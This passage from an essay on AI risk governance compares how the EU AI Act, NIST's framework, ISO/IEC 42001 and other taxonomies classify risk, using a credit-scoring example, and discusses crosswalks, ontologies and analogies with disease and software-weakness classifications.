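NIST's generative AI profile, from July 2024, adds 12 areas of risk that such systems create or make worse. Dhiman counts more than 200 suggested actions in it, each tied to one of the four functions. The areas include confabulation, harmful bias, how people and AI work together, and components from outside suppliers. The profile mixes levels that other taxonomies try to separate, since confabulation is something a model does and a supplier's component is a possible source of trouble. This mixing matters less than it would in a law, because an organisation uses the 12 areas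 as prompts for its own assessment and no duty depends on which one it picks.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. An accredited body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, which typically lasts three years with annual checks. The organisation must assess its risks, but the standard does not define which uses are high-risk or unacceptable.

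| | EU AI Act | NIST's framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it classifies or assesses | The intended use of a system | Risks in a particular setting | An organisation's management system |
| Who sets the test | Legislators | The organisation | An international standards committee |
| Result | A legal tier | A record of risks and responses | A certificate |
| Force | Binding, with fines | Voluntary | Voluntary |

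### One credit-scoring system, three verdicts

Suppose a software company sells a tool that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan, and a bank uses it to decide on applications. Annex III, in the wording reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons". The tool is therefore in the high-risk tier as soon as the company decides it is for that purpose.

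The bank then follows NIST's framework and measures the risk. Rejected applicants never get the chance to repay, so the bank lends to a random sample of them to see how many would. The results suggest that, among 10,000 applicants a year, the tool rejects about 200 who would have repaid. Staff who review the rejections catch 180 of these mistakes, which leaves 20. Error rates are similar for men and women, and applicants can appeal. The bank could reasonably describe the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards, as low. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so another bank might consider 20 unfair rejections too many.

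Even this measurement depends partly on the law, because to compare error rates between ethnic groups, the bank needs data that EU privacy law normally restricts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It gave companies that use high-risk systems a legal basis for processing such data to find and correct bias. The bank may do this only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and it must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

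Suppose the bank also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its tool is then high-risk in law, low in measured risk, and run by a certified organisation, and none of these facts implies another.

Under the EU AI Act, a listed system's high-risk label depends on its purpose, so a low measured risk does not remove it. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, provided the company documents its reasons, but the exemption excludes systems that profile people, as a credit-scoring tool does. A bank's test results may help to show that such a tool is accurate enough, but they can't change its tier.

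The absence of the label does not show that a risk is low, either. The entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. But if a bank's fraud detector wrongly froze 500 customers' accounts just before their rent was due, the bank would have to call the measured risk serious.

The certificate shows that an auditor found working procedures for managing AI. The bank might have 40 AI systems, and the auditor may not have tested this one. Good procedures can also lead to a bad decision, for instance if managers properly record a risk and then accept it. Conversely, a small lender with no certificate might meet every legal duty.

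Dhiman, who also uses credit scoring as an example, advises companies to record the three verdicts separately and never average them. This seems right, because an average of "high-risk", "low" and "certified" would be useless to a regulator, an engineer or a customer.

Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 released in September 2025, separates risks that arise in the technology from those that arise in its use. The technological risks have a fairly close counterpart in EU law. The European Union describes its requirements for high-risk systems as addressing bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency, all of which can originate in a model or its data. A developer could probably use many of the same tests in China and the EU.

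The two approaches differ on which systems need those tests. If the same biased model is used to score loan applicants and to recommend films, the source of risk is the same, but the AI Act imposes heavy duties on the first use and few or none on the second. An engineer therefore cannot work out a system's EU tier from the source of risk alone, or what to repair from the tier alone.

### Mistaking a certificate for compliance

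Dhiman warns that treating a voluntary certificate as proof of legal compliance is a category error that can create liability. Suppose the bank buys its tool from a certified company and files the certificate as evidence that the tool meets the AI Act. Article 10 of the Act sets requirements for the data used to develop each high-risk system. The certificate may show that the seller has a data quality policy, but not that the data for this tool included enough young borrowers to score them fairly.

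The bank also has its own duties. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, explains that an organisation must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it uses AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness. The seller's certificate can't replace this assessment. If the bank assumes that it can, perhaps nobody will ask what happens to a family that the tool wrongly turns down.

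A buyer who wants independent reassurance may give too much weight to a certificate for something other than compliance with the Act, because it may be the only document in the file from an independent assessor. Among the uses in Annex III, the Act currently involves outside assessment bodies only for biometric systems, so a company that sells a credit-scoring tool, for example, assesses its own compliance.

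Lawmakers can give voluntary frameworks legal effect. Colorado's original AI law accepted both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence. But the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026, so a company that had sought certification for that defence would have had to check whether it still helped. Because any legal value of the certificate came from the statute, the same certificate could have had none in another state.

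### Harmonised standards and the delay

The EU uses *harmonised standards* to connect legal categories to engineering. Since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman, many EU laws have set only essential requirements and left technical details to these standards. The AI Act follows this model. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains that lawmakers deliberately kept the requirements for high-risk systems abstract and relied on standards to make them more prescriptive.

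For example, Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify what a developer must do in practice. A standard could specify which errors a credit-scoring company should count, what data it should use and how it should report the results.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards. The committee was set up in June 2021, and its experts from industry, academia and society join through their national standards bodies. Their work involves judgements about fairness as well as technical ones. If the error rates for two groups of borrowers cannot all be equal, a committee that decides which rates a company must report also decides which kind of unfairness will be visible.

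Following a standard is voluntary but brings a legal advantage called the *presumption of conformity*. If a system meets a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the corresponding requirements, and the burden of proof shifts to the public authorities. Article 40, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, grants this presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A system that meets a standard on accuracy would therefore not be presumed to meet the requirements on human oversight.

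ISO/IEC 42001 does not currently bring this advantage. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* describes it as a strong candidate for harmonisation. But the 2026 paper also reports that the harmonised standards for the Act had missed their deadline and were still unpublished, so a credit-scoring company had no harmonised standard to follow at that point.

The Omnibus names the late standards as a problem without explaining why they are late. Differences in vocabulary may explain part of the delay, though probably not all of it. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* notes that the terms in the standards under development are not necessarily consistent with those in the Act. Existing standards can also differ widely from the Act. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. A bank whose objective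 is profit could therefore call an unfair credit-scoring tool a small risk if few rejected applicants are likely to sue. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so the same tool might be a large risk under the Act. Drafters who start from existing standards have to deal with such differences before they can write a test.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union blames the postponement on missing standards and guidance and on delays in setting up national authorities, and says keeping the old date could have raised costs significantly. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late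 again, and companies will then have to show compliance in some other way.

The rules are more lenient for systems already on the market. Suppose one company first sells a high-risk credit-scoring tool in November 2027 and a competitor first sells an equally risky one in January 2028. Only the second company has to meet the requirements straight away. The first can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design, although tools for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. This may be a reasonable way to avoid disrupting businesses, but it means that a company's duties depend on when it first sold a system as well as on the system's use and risk.

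### Whether the mismatch does any harm

One complaint about having several classifications is that companies duplicate work. Dhiman describes firms where the security team pursues ISO certification, engineers adopt NIST's framework and lawyers interpret the AI Act, each with their own inventory of AI systems and risk register. In the bank, three teams might record one test of the credit-scoring tool in three formats. If the test changes, somebody has to update all three records, and an outdated one could mislead whoever relies on it.

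EU lawmakers accept that duplication is a problem, at least between the AI Act and other product laws. The Omnibus exempts machinery from most of the Act and moves the corresponding AI requirements into machinery law. It also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where other product laws already provide equal protection, so that some of the Act's requirements can be limited. The European Union expects new standards covering both sets of rules to reduce repeated testing, paperwork and compliance costs.

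Neither the Omnibus nor Dhiman estimates the cost of duplication. Dhiman proposes a way to reuse evidence across the three instruments but leaves measuring the savings to future research. The lawmakers' examples also concern overlapping legal duties, which would remain even if every law used the same names for risks. These examples are therefore good evidence of duplication but weaker evidence that inconsistent taxonomies cause it.

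Another complaint is that companies can choose whichever classification suits them. A seller might tell customers that its credit-scoring tool is "low risk" based on its own assessment, without mentioning the tool's legal tier. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a law firm's account of the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that classification depends mainly on the purpose the provider states. A seller could therefore also try to influence the tier by describing its tool as software for "customer insight".

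The draft guidelines make it harder for companies to avoid the high-risk category. They take account of instructions, technical documents and advertising, so a brochure promising banks better predictions of repayment would reveal that the system is meant for assessing credit. If a system has a broad purpose that includes one high-risk use, the whole system counts as high-risk. These rules show that the Commission takes such avoidance seriously, but are not evidence of how often companies attempt it.

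Defenders of the differences can reply that instruments with different purposes should classify risk differently. According to the official text published by the Council of the European Union, the AI Act has to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and let AI products move freely between EU countries. Both aims favour a list, because a company can check it before spending money on development, and two companies that sell the same kind of tool have the same duties in every member state. The bank, by contrast, gets its risk measurement much later, after an experiment, and another bank might have measured the risk differently.

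Classifying systems by list also produces mistakes. Dhiman cites legal scholars who criticise the Act's tiers as static and insensitive to the harm a system causes in practice. A carefully run credit-scoring tool gets the same label as a reckless one, and a harmful use that nobody thought to list may be missed. Measurement in context handles these cases better, but it would be a poor basis for assigning legal duties, because the company with those duties would also do the measuring.

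The Omnibus contains an example of why one law may need more than one classification. It adds a list of codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems. Some codes refer to types of product or biometric system, and others refer to technology, such as machine learning on text, machine learning on images, or generative AI. An organisation has to say which codes it wants to work under, because experts on medical images may know little about language models. This classification helps match assessors to systems but would be useless for deciding which uses threaten people's rights, so using one set of categories for both decisions would make at least one of them worse.

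The second side therefore seems right that the verdicts should differ, but the first side is right that the evidence behind them should be shared, since three teams gain nothing by repeating one test. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because a company can use one record of its error rates to answer three different questions.

### Which risks official documents leave out

Differences between instruments would matter more if they caused everyone to miss the same risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* is the largest attempt to check this. As of March 2026, it covers more than 1,000 laws, proposals, standards and other documents from an archive at CSET. A language model sorts them by the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy and by other attributes.

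The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the documents most often cover security weaknesses, failures of governance, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. They least often cover the welfare of AI systems, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, centralised power and environmental harm. These less-covered risks tend to be social, economic or new, and are further from what regulators already know how to handle.

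*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 US federal documents from this collection more closely, counting how many mention each risk and how many of those describe governance measures in detail. The table compares some of the results with the share of the 74 frameworks in the MIT review that include the same risk.

| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Share of those with detailed measures | Frameworks that include it |
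|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 37% | 16% | 21% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 18% | 33% | 26% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 43% | 60% |
| Unfair discrimination | 13% | 43% | 63% |
| False or misleading information | 13% | 27% | 37% |
| Centralised power | 3% | 5% | 41% |
| Multi-agent risks | 1% | 11% | 7% |

Most percentages are lower for the federal documents, as expected, since a framework lists risks and a bill may cover a single subject. The order of the risks is more informative. Competitive dynamics ranks first among these risks in the federal documents but near the bottom in the frameworks, perhaps because American politicians often discuss AI as a race with other countries. Centralised power is fairly common in the frameworks, and experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues ranked it among the five most severe risks, but only 21 of the 684 documents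 mention it and only one describes detailed measures.

The other risks also get little detail. For every risk, at most half of the documents that mention it describe measures in detail. Hung and colleagues suggest that some of this brevity may be deliberate, to keep rules flexible. It may also mean that officials acknowledge a risk without saying what to do about it.

The study also covers sectors, which makes it relevant to the credit-scoring case. Experts gave finance and insurance a median rating of "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 of the documents (14%) mention the sector. Among documents about fraud and scams, the share is still only 20%. To score such differences, Hung and colleagues convert the experts' rating for each risk from a scale of 1 to 5 into a scale of 0 to 1, then subtract the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. A rating of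 5 and a share of 20% give a score of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Hung and colleagues intend this score only for ranking sectors. It does not measure the size of a gap in the law, since it would reach zero in that example only if every document about fraud mentioned finance, which nobody would want. They also warn that the archive mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI without being about it. For example, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has banned discrimination in lending since the 1970s. A bank that used a biased credit-scoring tool could break this law, but a map of AI documents would not include it.

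The classifications are uncertain as well. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team chose its language model by comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to report coverage that isn't there when a document contains language about governance. For this reason, an earlier version of the map, the Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, said that its high ranking for governance failure was unreliable. Hung and colleagues count a document under that heading only if it describes how governance might fail, but the count still depends on the same model. Because most of the documents are American, the map provides little evidence of what EU law leaves out.

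*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a forum post, gives a bleaker picture based on a smaller exercise. It scored 21 instruments on 29 risks, from 0 for a risk that an instrument does not address to 3 for one with both safeguards and enforcement, and the average was 0.64. An average this low is compatible with a sensible division of labour. If each instrument dealt fully with 6 of the 29 risks and ignored the rest, the average would be 18/29, or about 0.62, yet with coverage spread evenly, about four instruments would deal fully with each risk. The post's finding that economic and societal risks go almost entirely unaddressed is more worrying, because it suggests that the instruments leave out the same risks. The MIT map shows a similar pattern, although the post's finding rests on one person's scores.

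Some of the gaps exist because AI agents are new, rather than because the categories are inconsistent. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the major regulations are older than the widespread use of agents. The new EU codes for assessors mention agents only under "emerging AI technologies", in a class for anything the other codes do not cover. Only nine of the 684 federal documents mention multi-agent risks. If governments had agreed on a single taxonomy five years ago, it would probably have left out these risks too.

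## One common standard, or translation between many

Taxonomies written before AI agents became common now need categories for agents, and updating one list takes less work than updating dozens. This is one reason some officials and researchers want a shared classification. Others would keep the existing taxonomies and link them, so that a company that has sorted its risks under one can find the matching entries in another. A third option is to leave the differences alone, because people who classify risks for different purposes may need different categories.

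### The case for a shared classification

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) calls shared terminologies and taxonomies "essential" for managing AI risks in compatible ways. The Council, a forum that the EU and the United States set up in 2021 to cooperate on technology, expected common definitions to lead to compatible measurements. If European and American officials mean the same thing by "robustness", a developer can test a model once and show both the result. The Council also planned a joint tracker of AI risks and risk categories, based partly on recorded incidents.

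Experts from the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council began by defining terms. The *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2023, defines 65 terms, often by combining an EU definition with an American one. The definitions were sometimes hard to combine. For "adversarial machine learning", the EU definition described an input designed to make a model fail, while the American one described the practice of designing models that resist attacks. The first edition joined the two, but the second defines the term only as a field of study.

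The second edition came out in April 2024, with 13 new terms and 24 amended ones. It puts "confabulation" and "hallucination" in one entry, so a reader who knows either word will find the other. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council had asked for outside comments, and the 34 contributions it received did not mention 24 of the original terms. The experts took this as a sign of emerging consensus, but people may also have had nothing to say about those terms or no time to comment on them.

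Despite its title, the document is mostly a glossary. Two auditors could use it to agree on what data poisoning is, but not on whether to file it under security or data quality. The experts also left out terms that legislators were still defining, which probably included some of the most important. Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024) reports that Margrethe Vestager, then a senior European Commissioner, expected future work to produce more tangible results, such as benchmarks. But the European Commission's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap* (2023) had already made clear that both sides would keep full autonomy and that the Council would not produce standards. In *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (March 2025), the Polish research institute PISM expected the Council to matter less than before.

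Researchers have gone further than the diplomats in proposing common categories. Slattery and colleagues offered the two MIT taxonomies as a common frame of reference for risks, and a related team, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), has since tried to provide one for mitigations. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents. The team tried sorting them by the stage of risk management, the stage of a system's life, the people who act, the risk addressed, and whether the mitigation changes the model or human behaviour. Combining the stage of a system's life with the split between technical and human measures worked best as a starting point. After three rounds of changes, the team had four categories and 23 subcategories, which covered 98% of the mitigations.

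That figure is less impressive because the team changed the categories when remedies did not fit. NIST's generative AI profile and a British government paper together supplied 45% of the remedies, so a frame of reference built from the literature will partly reflect the sources with the longest lists.

*Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, a proposal for companies by Leone de Castris, compares two ISO/IEC standards, NIST's framework and China's safety framework, and combines them in one table. It was published by the AI Standards Hub, a British project. The table has a technical layer, for data, models and other components, and an application layer, for the system's interaction with its surroundings. Each layer lists sources of risk and the hazards they can lead to. Discriminatory outputs appear under data, models and applications, since a hiring tool, for example, can become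 unfair at any of these points.

Leone de Castris also combines ISO's definition of risk, based on an organisation's objectives, with the AI Act's, based on harm. A company would therefore record both the loss of privacy and the fine it might pay for misusing personal data. But all four frameworks were meant for organisations, and the table doesn't list job losses or concentrated power as hazards. Leone de Castris calls the table tentative and incomplete.

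Any of these proposals would make communication easier if everyone adopted it. But the MIT team and Leone de Castris have already produced different common references, and neither has the authority to make anyone use theirs.

### Linking taxonomies instead of merging them

Bagehorn and colleagues point out that many people have already organised their work under an existing taxonomy and would find it hard to adopt another. IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of free tools, is meant to spare them the switch. In an example from Vejsbjerg and colleagues, a user planning a medical chatbot describes it and picks a taxonomy, and a language model suggests risks from that taxonomy. If the user picks NIST's taxonomy and opens the entry on confabulation, the tool shows related entries from other taxonomies, along with possible safeguards and tests.

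The version that Vejsbjerg and colleagues describe includes nine taxonomies, and companies can add their own. Its online demonstration had received more than 5,700 visits, and informal feedback was positive. This suggests interest, but nobody has shown that the tool helps people find risks they would otherwise have missed.

The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) and the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) describe how a system, its risks and the people it affects are connected. An ontology is a formal, machine-readable description of kinds of things and the relations between them. AIRO defines 56 kinds of thing, such as "purpose", "risk source" and "impact", and VAIR adds 402 more specific terms.

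*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* applies ontologies to a face-recognition system that Uber used to check its drivers' identities. If the system failed to recognise a driver twice in a row, the driver could lose the job, and the failures particularly affected ethnic minorities. An ontology can record that a system with a certain purpose uses face recognition, that its errors are a risk, and that drivers bear the impact, while a flat list might contain only "bias" or "unfair dismissal". An engineer and an employment lawyer could start from different parts of the ontology's record.

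AIRO and VAIR are now part of the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains. The group had focused on personal data but later added separate modules for AI and the AI Act. A vocabulary published by a W3C community group does not automatically become an official web standard, so companies don't have to use it.

So far most have not used it for this purpose. The 2026 paper examined 63 works that cite AIRO and found that 22 reused it in some way, but it identified only two that did so through the Data Privacy Vocabulary, one of which was the Eticas taxonomy. IBM has also built on AIRO, so the ontology has some influence outside universities even though few people use the shared version.

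Dhiman's *Unified AI Governance Taxonomy* takes a similar approach to legal and organisational duties. It groups them into eight areas, such as data governance and human oversight, and links each control to its source in ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework or the AI Act. A bank could keep one record of the data behind its credit-scoring tool and link it to all three, but it would still record separately whether the tool meets each one's requirements. Dhiman has worked through two examples but has not yet tested the taxonomy in real organisations.

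### Different categories for different purposes

Dhiman keeps the verdicts apart because the three instruments address different questions, and this reasoning also supports a more sceptical view of standardisation. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council accepted a version of this argument. Its experts worked on common terms but did not aim for complete harmonisation, because legal, social and cultural differences may call for different definitions.

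A taxonomy of hiring tools that served legislators, testers and courts would have to include purposes, mechanisms and harms, so it would be several taxonomies in one document.

This argument is persuasive, but it can also be used to defend differences that help nobody, such as one organisation saying "confabulation" where another says "hallucination". A reasonable test is whether anyone would make a worse decision if two taxonomies used the same category. By this test, there is little reason to keep both terms for errors such as made-up court cases, but the AI Act should keep a category for credit scoring even if a bank's engineers have no use for it.

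People also reuse information for different purposes. A journalist's report of an unfair hiring tool may become an entry in an incident database, then prompt a regulator to investigate, and finally become evidence in court. Even if people at each stage are right to use their own categories, somebody has to translate between those categories.

### How a crosswalk works

A *crosswalk* is a table that matches the categories in one taxonomy to those in another. The most common types of match come from SKOS, a W3C standard for describing thesauruses and classifications. The examples below come from the mapping data that IBM publishes with its tools.

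| Match | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | People can use either entry in place of the other | IBM's "impact on the environment" and NIST's "environmental impacts" |
| Close | The entries are similar enough to swap for some purposes | IBM's "toxic output" and NIST's "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content" |
| Broader | The second entry includes the first and more besides | IBM's "evasion attack" and NIST's "information security" |
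| Narrower | The second entry covers only part of the first | NIST's "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" and IBM's "harmful code generation" |
| Related | The entries are connected in some other way | IBM's "toxic output" and AILuminate's "violent crimes" |

The type of match determines what a user can do with it. A company that has tested for a risk in one taxonomy can probably reuse the result for an exact match in another, but not for a broader one. For example, a model that resists evasion attacks may still leak passwords, so a good result for the IBM entry does not show that the model is secure across NIST's whole category of information security. A related match only helps the user decide where to look next.

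Exact matches can be chained safely, because if A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Close matches can't, because small differences add up. Suppose four categories each cover ten kinds of case, and each shares eight with the next. The first and last might have only four in common. After five steps, two categories could have none in common.

IBM's data contains a real chain of three close matches:

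1. NIST's "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content", which includes sexual images of people who did not consent, is a close match for IBM's "toxic output".
2. "Toxic output", which covers hateful, abusive and obscene content, is a close match for NIST's "dangerous, violent, or hateful content".
3. That category is a close match for "dangerous or violent content" in a framework from the company Credo AI, which includes instructions for committing crimes.

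Each step is defensible, but the chain links fake sexual images to instructions for crimes. A company that followed it might test whether an image generator can undress people and conclude that it had also checked whether its chatbot explains how to rob a shop. NIST deliberately put the first and third of these four categories in separate risk areas, and linking them through IBM's broader idea of toxicity would undo that distinction.

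Individual matches can also be wrong. IBM's data lists "human exploitation" as a narrower match for NIST's category of obscene content, but in IBM's Atlas that entry covers the poor treatment of workers who prepare training data. The word "exploitation" probably caused the error. IBM also records NIST's "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" and AILuminate's "hate" as both a close match and a related match, so users have to guess how similar the two categories are.

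Another mistake is to match things of different kinds. Galdon Clavell and colleagues do not treat unequal outcomes for protected groups as an exact match for an impact assessment, because an employer can complete the assessment and still use a tool that rejects qualified women.

For the same reason, Galdon Clavell and colleagues seem wrong to still call this pair a close match. Close matches are supposed to be interchangeable for at least some purposes, and it is hard to think of a purpose for which an assessment could replace the harm it is meant to find. "Related" would be a safer label, and an ontology would be better still because it can specify the relation. AIRO, for example, has a separate concept for measures that detect or reduce a risk, and IBM's data links risks to recommended actions without treating the two as equivalent.

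### What a hub saves and what it costs

Linking every taxonomy directly to every other requires a crosswalk for each pair, or n(n − 1)/2 for n taxonomies, so the number grows quickly. The 74 frameworks in the MIT review would need 74 × 73/2 = 2,701 crosswalks. Linking each one to a central vocabulary, or *hub*, would require only 74.

If each crosswalk took one person a week, the direct links would take about 52 years and the hub about 17 months. Adding another framework would require 74 more crosswalks without the hub and one with it. When NIST revises its framework, the hub also reduces the number of crosswalks somebody has to check from 73 to one.

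In practice, a hub saves less work than these figures suggest, because nobody needs all 2,701 crosswalks. The bank with the credit-scoring tool needs to connect three instruments, which takes three crosswalks with or without a hub. Language models may also make direct crosswalks much easier to draft. When Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues tried using them in 2025, the models sometimes invented, merged or missed remedies while extracting them from documents, but were more useful for suggesting categories that a person then checked. Models have improved since then, so most of the work may now be checking the matches and settling disagreements about them.

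Translating through a hub also takes two matches instead of one, and the mismatches can add up. Suppose a category in one taxonomy shares eight of ten kinds of case with the hub's category, which in turn shares eight of ten with a category in another taxonomy. The first and last categories may share only six, although someone linking the two taxonomies directly might have found a better match. A hub is therefore most reliable for narrow risks with many exact matches, such as a model revealing personal data. It is less reliable for discrimination, where the Eticas crosswalk has no exact matches.

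Whoever designs the hub also makes choices for everyone who uses it. The international standard on risk vocabulary counts both good and bad effects of uncertainty as risk. AIRO includes only potential harm, which is closer to the AI Act, and Vejsbjerg and colleagues have already largely adopted this definition for IBM's tools. The definition is sensible for preventing harm, but a hospital that records both the errors an AI system might make and the lives it might save could list only the errors under "risk".

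The hub can also lose distinctions. In IBM's data, 8 of the 12 hazard categories in the AILuminate benchmark, including hate, violent crimes, suicide and child sexual exploitation, have a related match with the MIT subdomain for toxic content. Suppose a tester gives two models 100 prompts about hate and 100 about child sexual exploitation. Model A fails 20 of the hate prompts and none of the others, while model B does the reverse. With the MIT subdomains as the hub, both models would have a 10% failure rate for toxic content, and a buyer who saw only that rate could not tell which one had failed the prompts about child sexual exploitation.

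A more detailed hub would preserve such distinctions but take more work to build and maintain. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* explains that an exhaustive, commonly agreed vocabulary was impractical, partly because it would need consensus among many interested groups. However, when legislators removed certain uses of AI from the draft list of high-risk systems, the researchers kept the terms in VAIR even though they no longer needed them. This is a good policy for a hub, because a distinction that is useless for one law may matter for another.

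### What diseases and software weaknesses have that AI lacks

Other fields with similar problems have agreed on common lists. Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that medicine distinguishes diseases from symptoms and treatments, and that software engineering distinguishes defects from the failures they cause and from the fixes. Both fields also have organisations that maintain the categories.

The best-known list is the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). It grew out of an 1893 list of causes of death, and the World Health Organization has maintained it since 1948. Member states adopted the eleventh edition in 2019, about three decades after the tenth, and it came into effect in 2022. Governments have agreed to use the ICD for their health statistics, so hospitals and statistical offices have a reason to learn it.

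The ICD also has detailed written rules for difficult cases. If a death certificate mentions diabetes, a fall and pneumonia, for example, coders follow these rules to choose one underlying cause. Nobody outside the MIT team has yet tested its similar rule for AI risks. Coders can classify every death because the ICD has categories for cases that are unspecified or don't fit elsewhere, but a country that uses these categories too often will learn little from its figures.

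Revising the ICD can change cause-of-death figures even when people's health has not changed. Before the United States switched from the ninth edition to the tenth, statisticians coded deaths from 1996 under both. Under the tenth, they attributed about 30% fewer deaths to influenza and pneumonia, and about 55% more to Alzheimer's disease. They could then allow for these differences when comparing years. People who revise AI taxonomies could likewise classify a sample of incidents under both the old and new versions.

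The *Common Weakness Enumeration* (CWE) lists more than 900 kinds of flaw that can make software or hardware insecure. The American non-profit MITRE has run it since 2006 with government funding and help from companies and researchers. Each weakness has a permanent number, and developers and researchers can view the same entries arranged in different ways. MITRE usually updates the list several times a year, which suits AI better than the ICD's pace. The CWE already has an entry for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a language model reads.

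The CWE is useful partly because separate systems handle other jobs. One catalogue records vulnerabilities in particular products, another describes patterns of attack, and a scoring system rates severity. Similarly, many hospitals use SNOMED CT, a much more detailed terminology than the ICD, for patient records and a crosswalk to the ICD for statistics. Both examples support standardisation for a given purpose, but neither field has one classification for everything.

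No organisation in AI has the World Health Organization's authority and also revises its categories as quickly as the CWE does. The MIT team updates its taxonomy regularly, but nobody has to use it. Regulators can make companies use legal categories, but only within their own jurisdictions. There is also no agreement on what to count. People who classify deaths or software flaws can start with a single death or flaw, whereas an AI taxonomy may start with a cause, a missing quality, a harm or a whole incident.

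AI risks may also be harder to agree on because they involve values. Pneumonia is the same disease in France and Japan, but the two countries may disagree about what counts as unfair hiring. This difference is easy to overstate, because medical classification has had to deal with moral disagreement too. The ICD listed homosexuality as a disorder until 1990. Having an accepted procedure for changing the list helped in dealing with such disagreement.

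If everyone depended on one AI taxonomy run by a central organisation, they would also depend on whoever paid for it. In April 2025, the American government's contract with MITRE, which covered the CWE, came within a day of expiring before officials extended it.

### Standards work under way

Most work at standards bodies concerns terms and procedures rather than a shared list of risks. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) is the main international standard for AI vocabulary. CEN and CENELEC approved it unchanged as a European standard in 2023, and standards bodies in 34 countries have to adopt it. But its definitions don't always match those in the AI Act, so a European developer may have to consult both. If they conflict, the law takes priority.

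CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI is also writing a risk management standard to support the Act. Leone de Castris expects it to define risk by the probability and severity of harm, as the Act does. ISO and IEC are adding companion standards to ISO/IEC 42001, such as one on assessing the impact of AI systems. Companies that use both sets of standards will still need to translate between the Act's definition of risk and ISO's.

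In the United States, NIST has released a test version of its *Glossary*, a spreadsheet of terms for trustworthy AI, with a final version to follow. According to Dhiman, NIST has also published crosswalks between its framework and international standards. NIST is revising that framework, so users will probably have to recheck the crosswalks when the new version appears.

The OECD has had the most success with a shared definition, though it defines AI systems rather than their risks. The Trade and Technology Council adopted it in the second edition of its glossary, and the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI use similar wording. The OECD also has a scheme for describing AI systems by their effects on people and the planet, economic context, data, model and task. In February 2025 it published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Governments that adopt the framework could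 collect comparable facts about each incident, such as who was hurt and what the system was for, before they agree on how to classify the risk.
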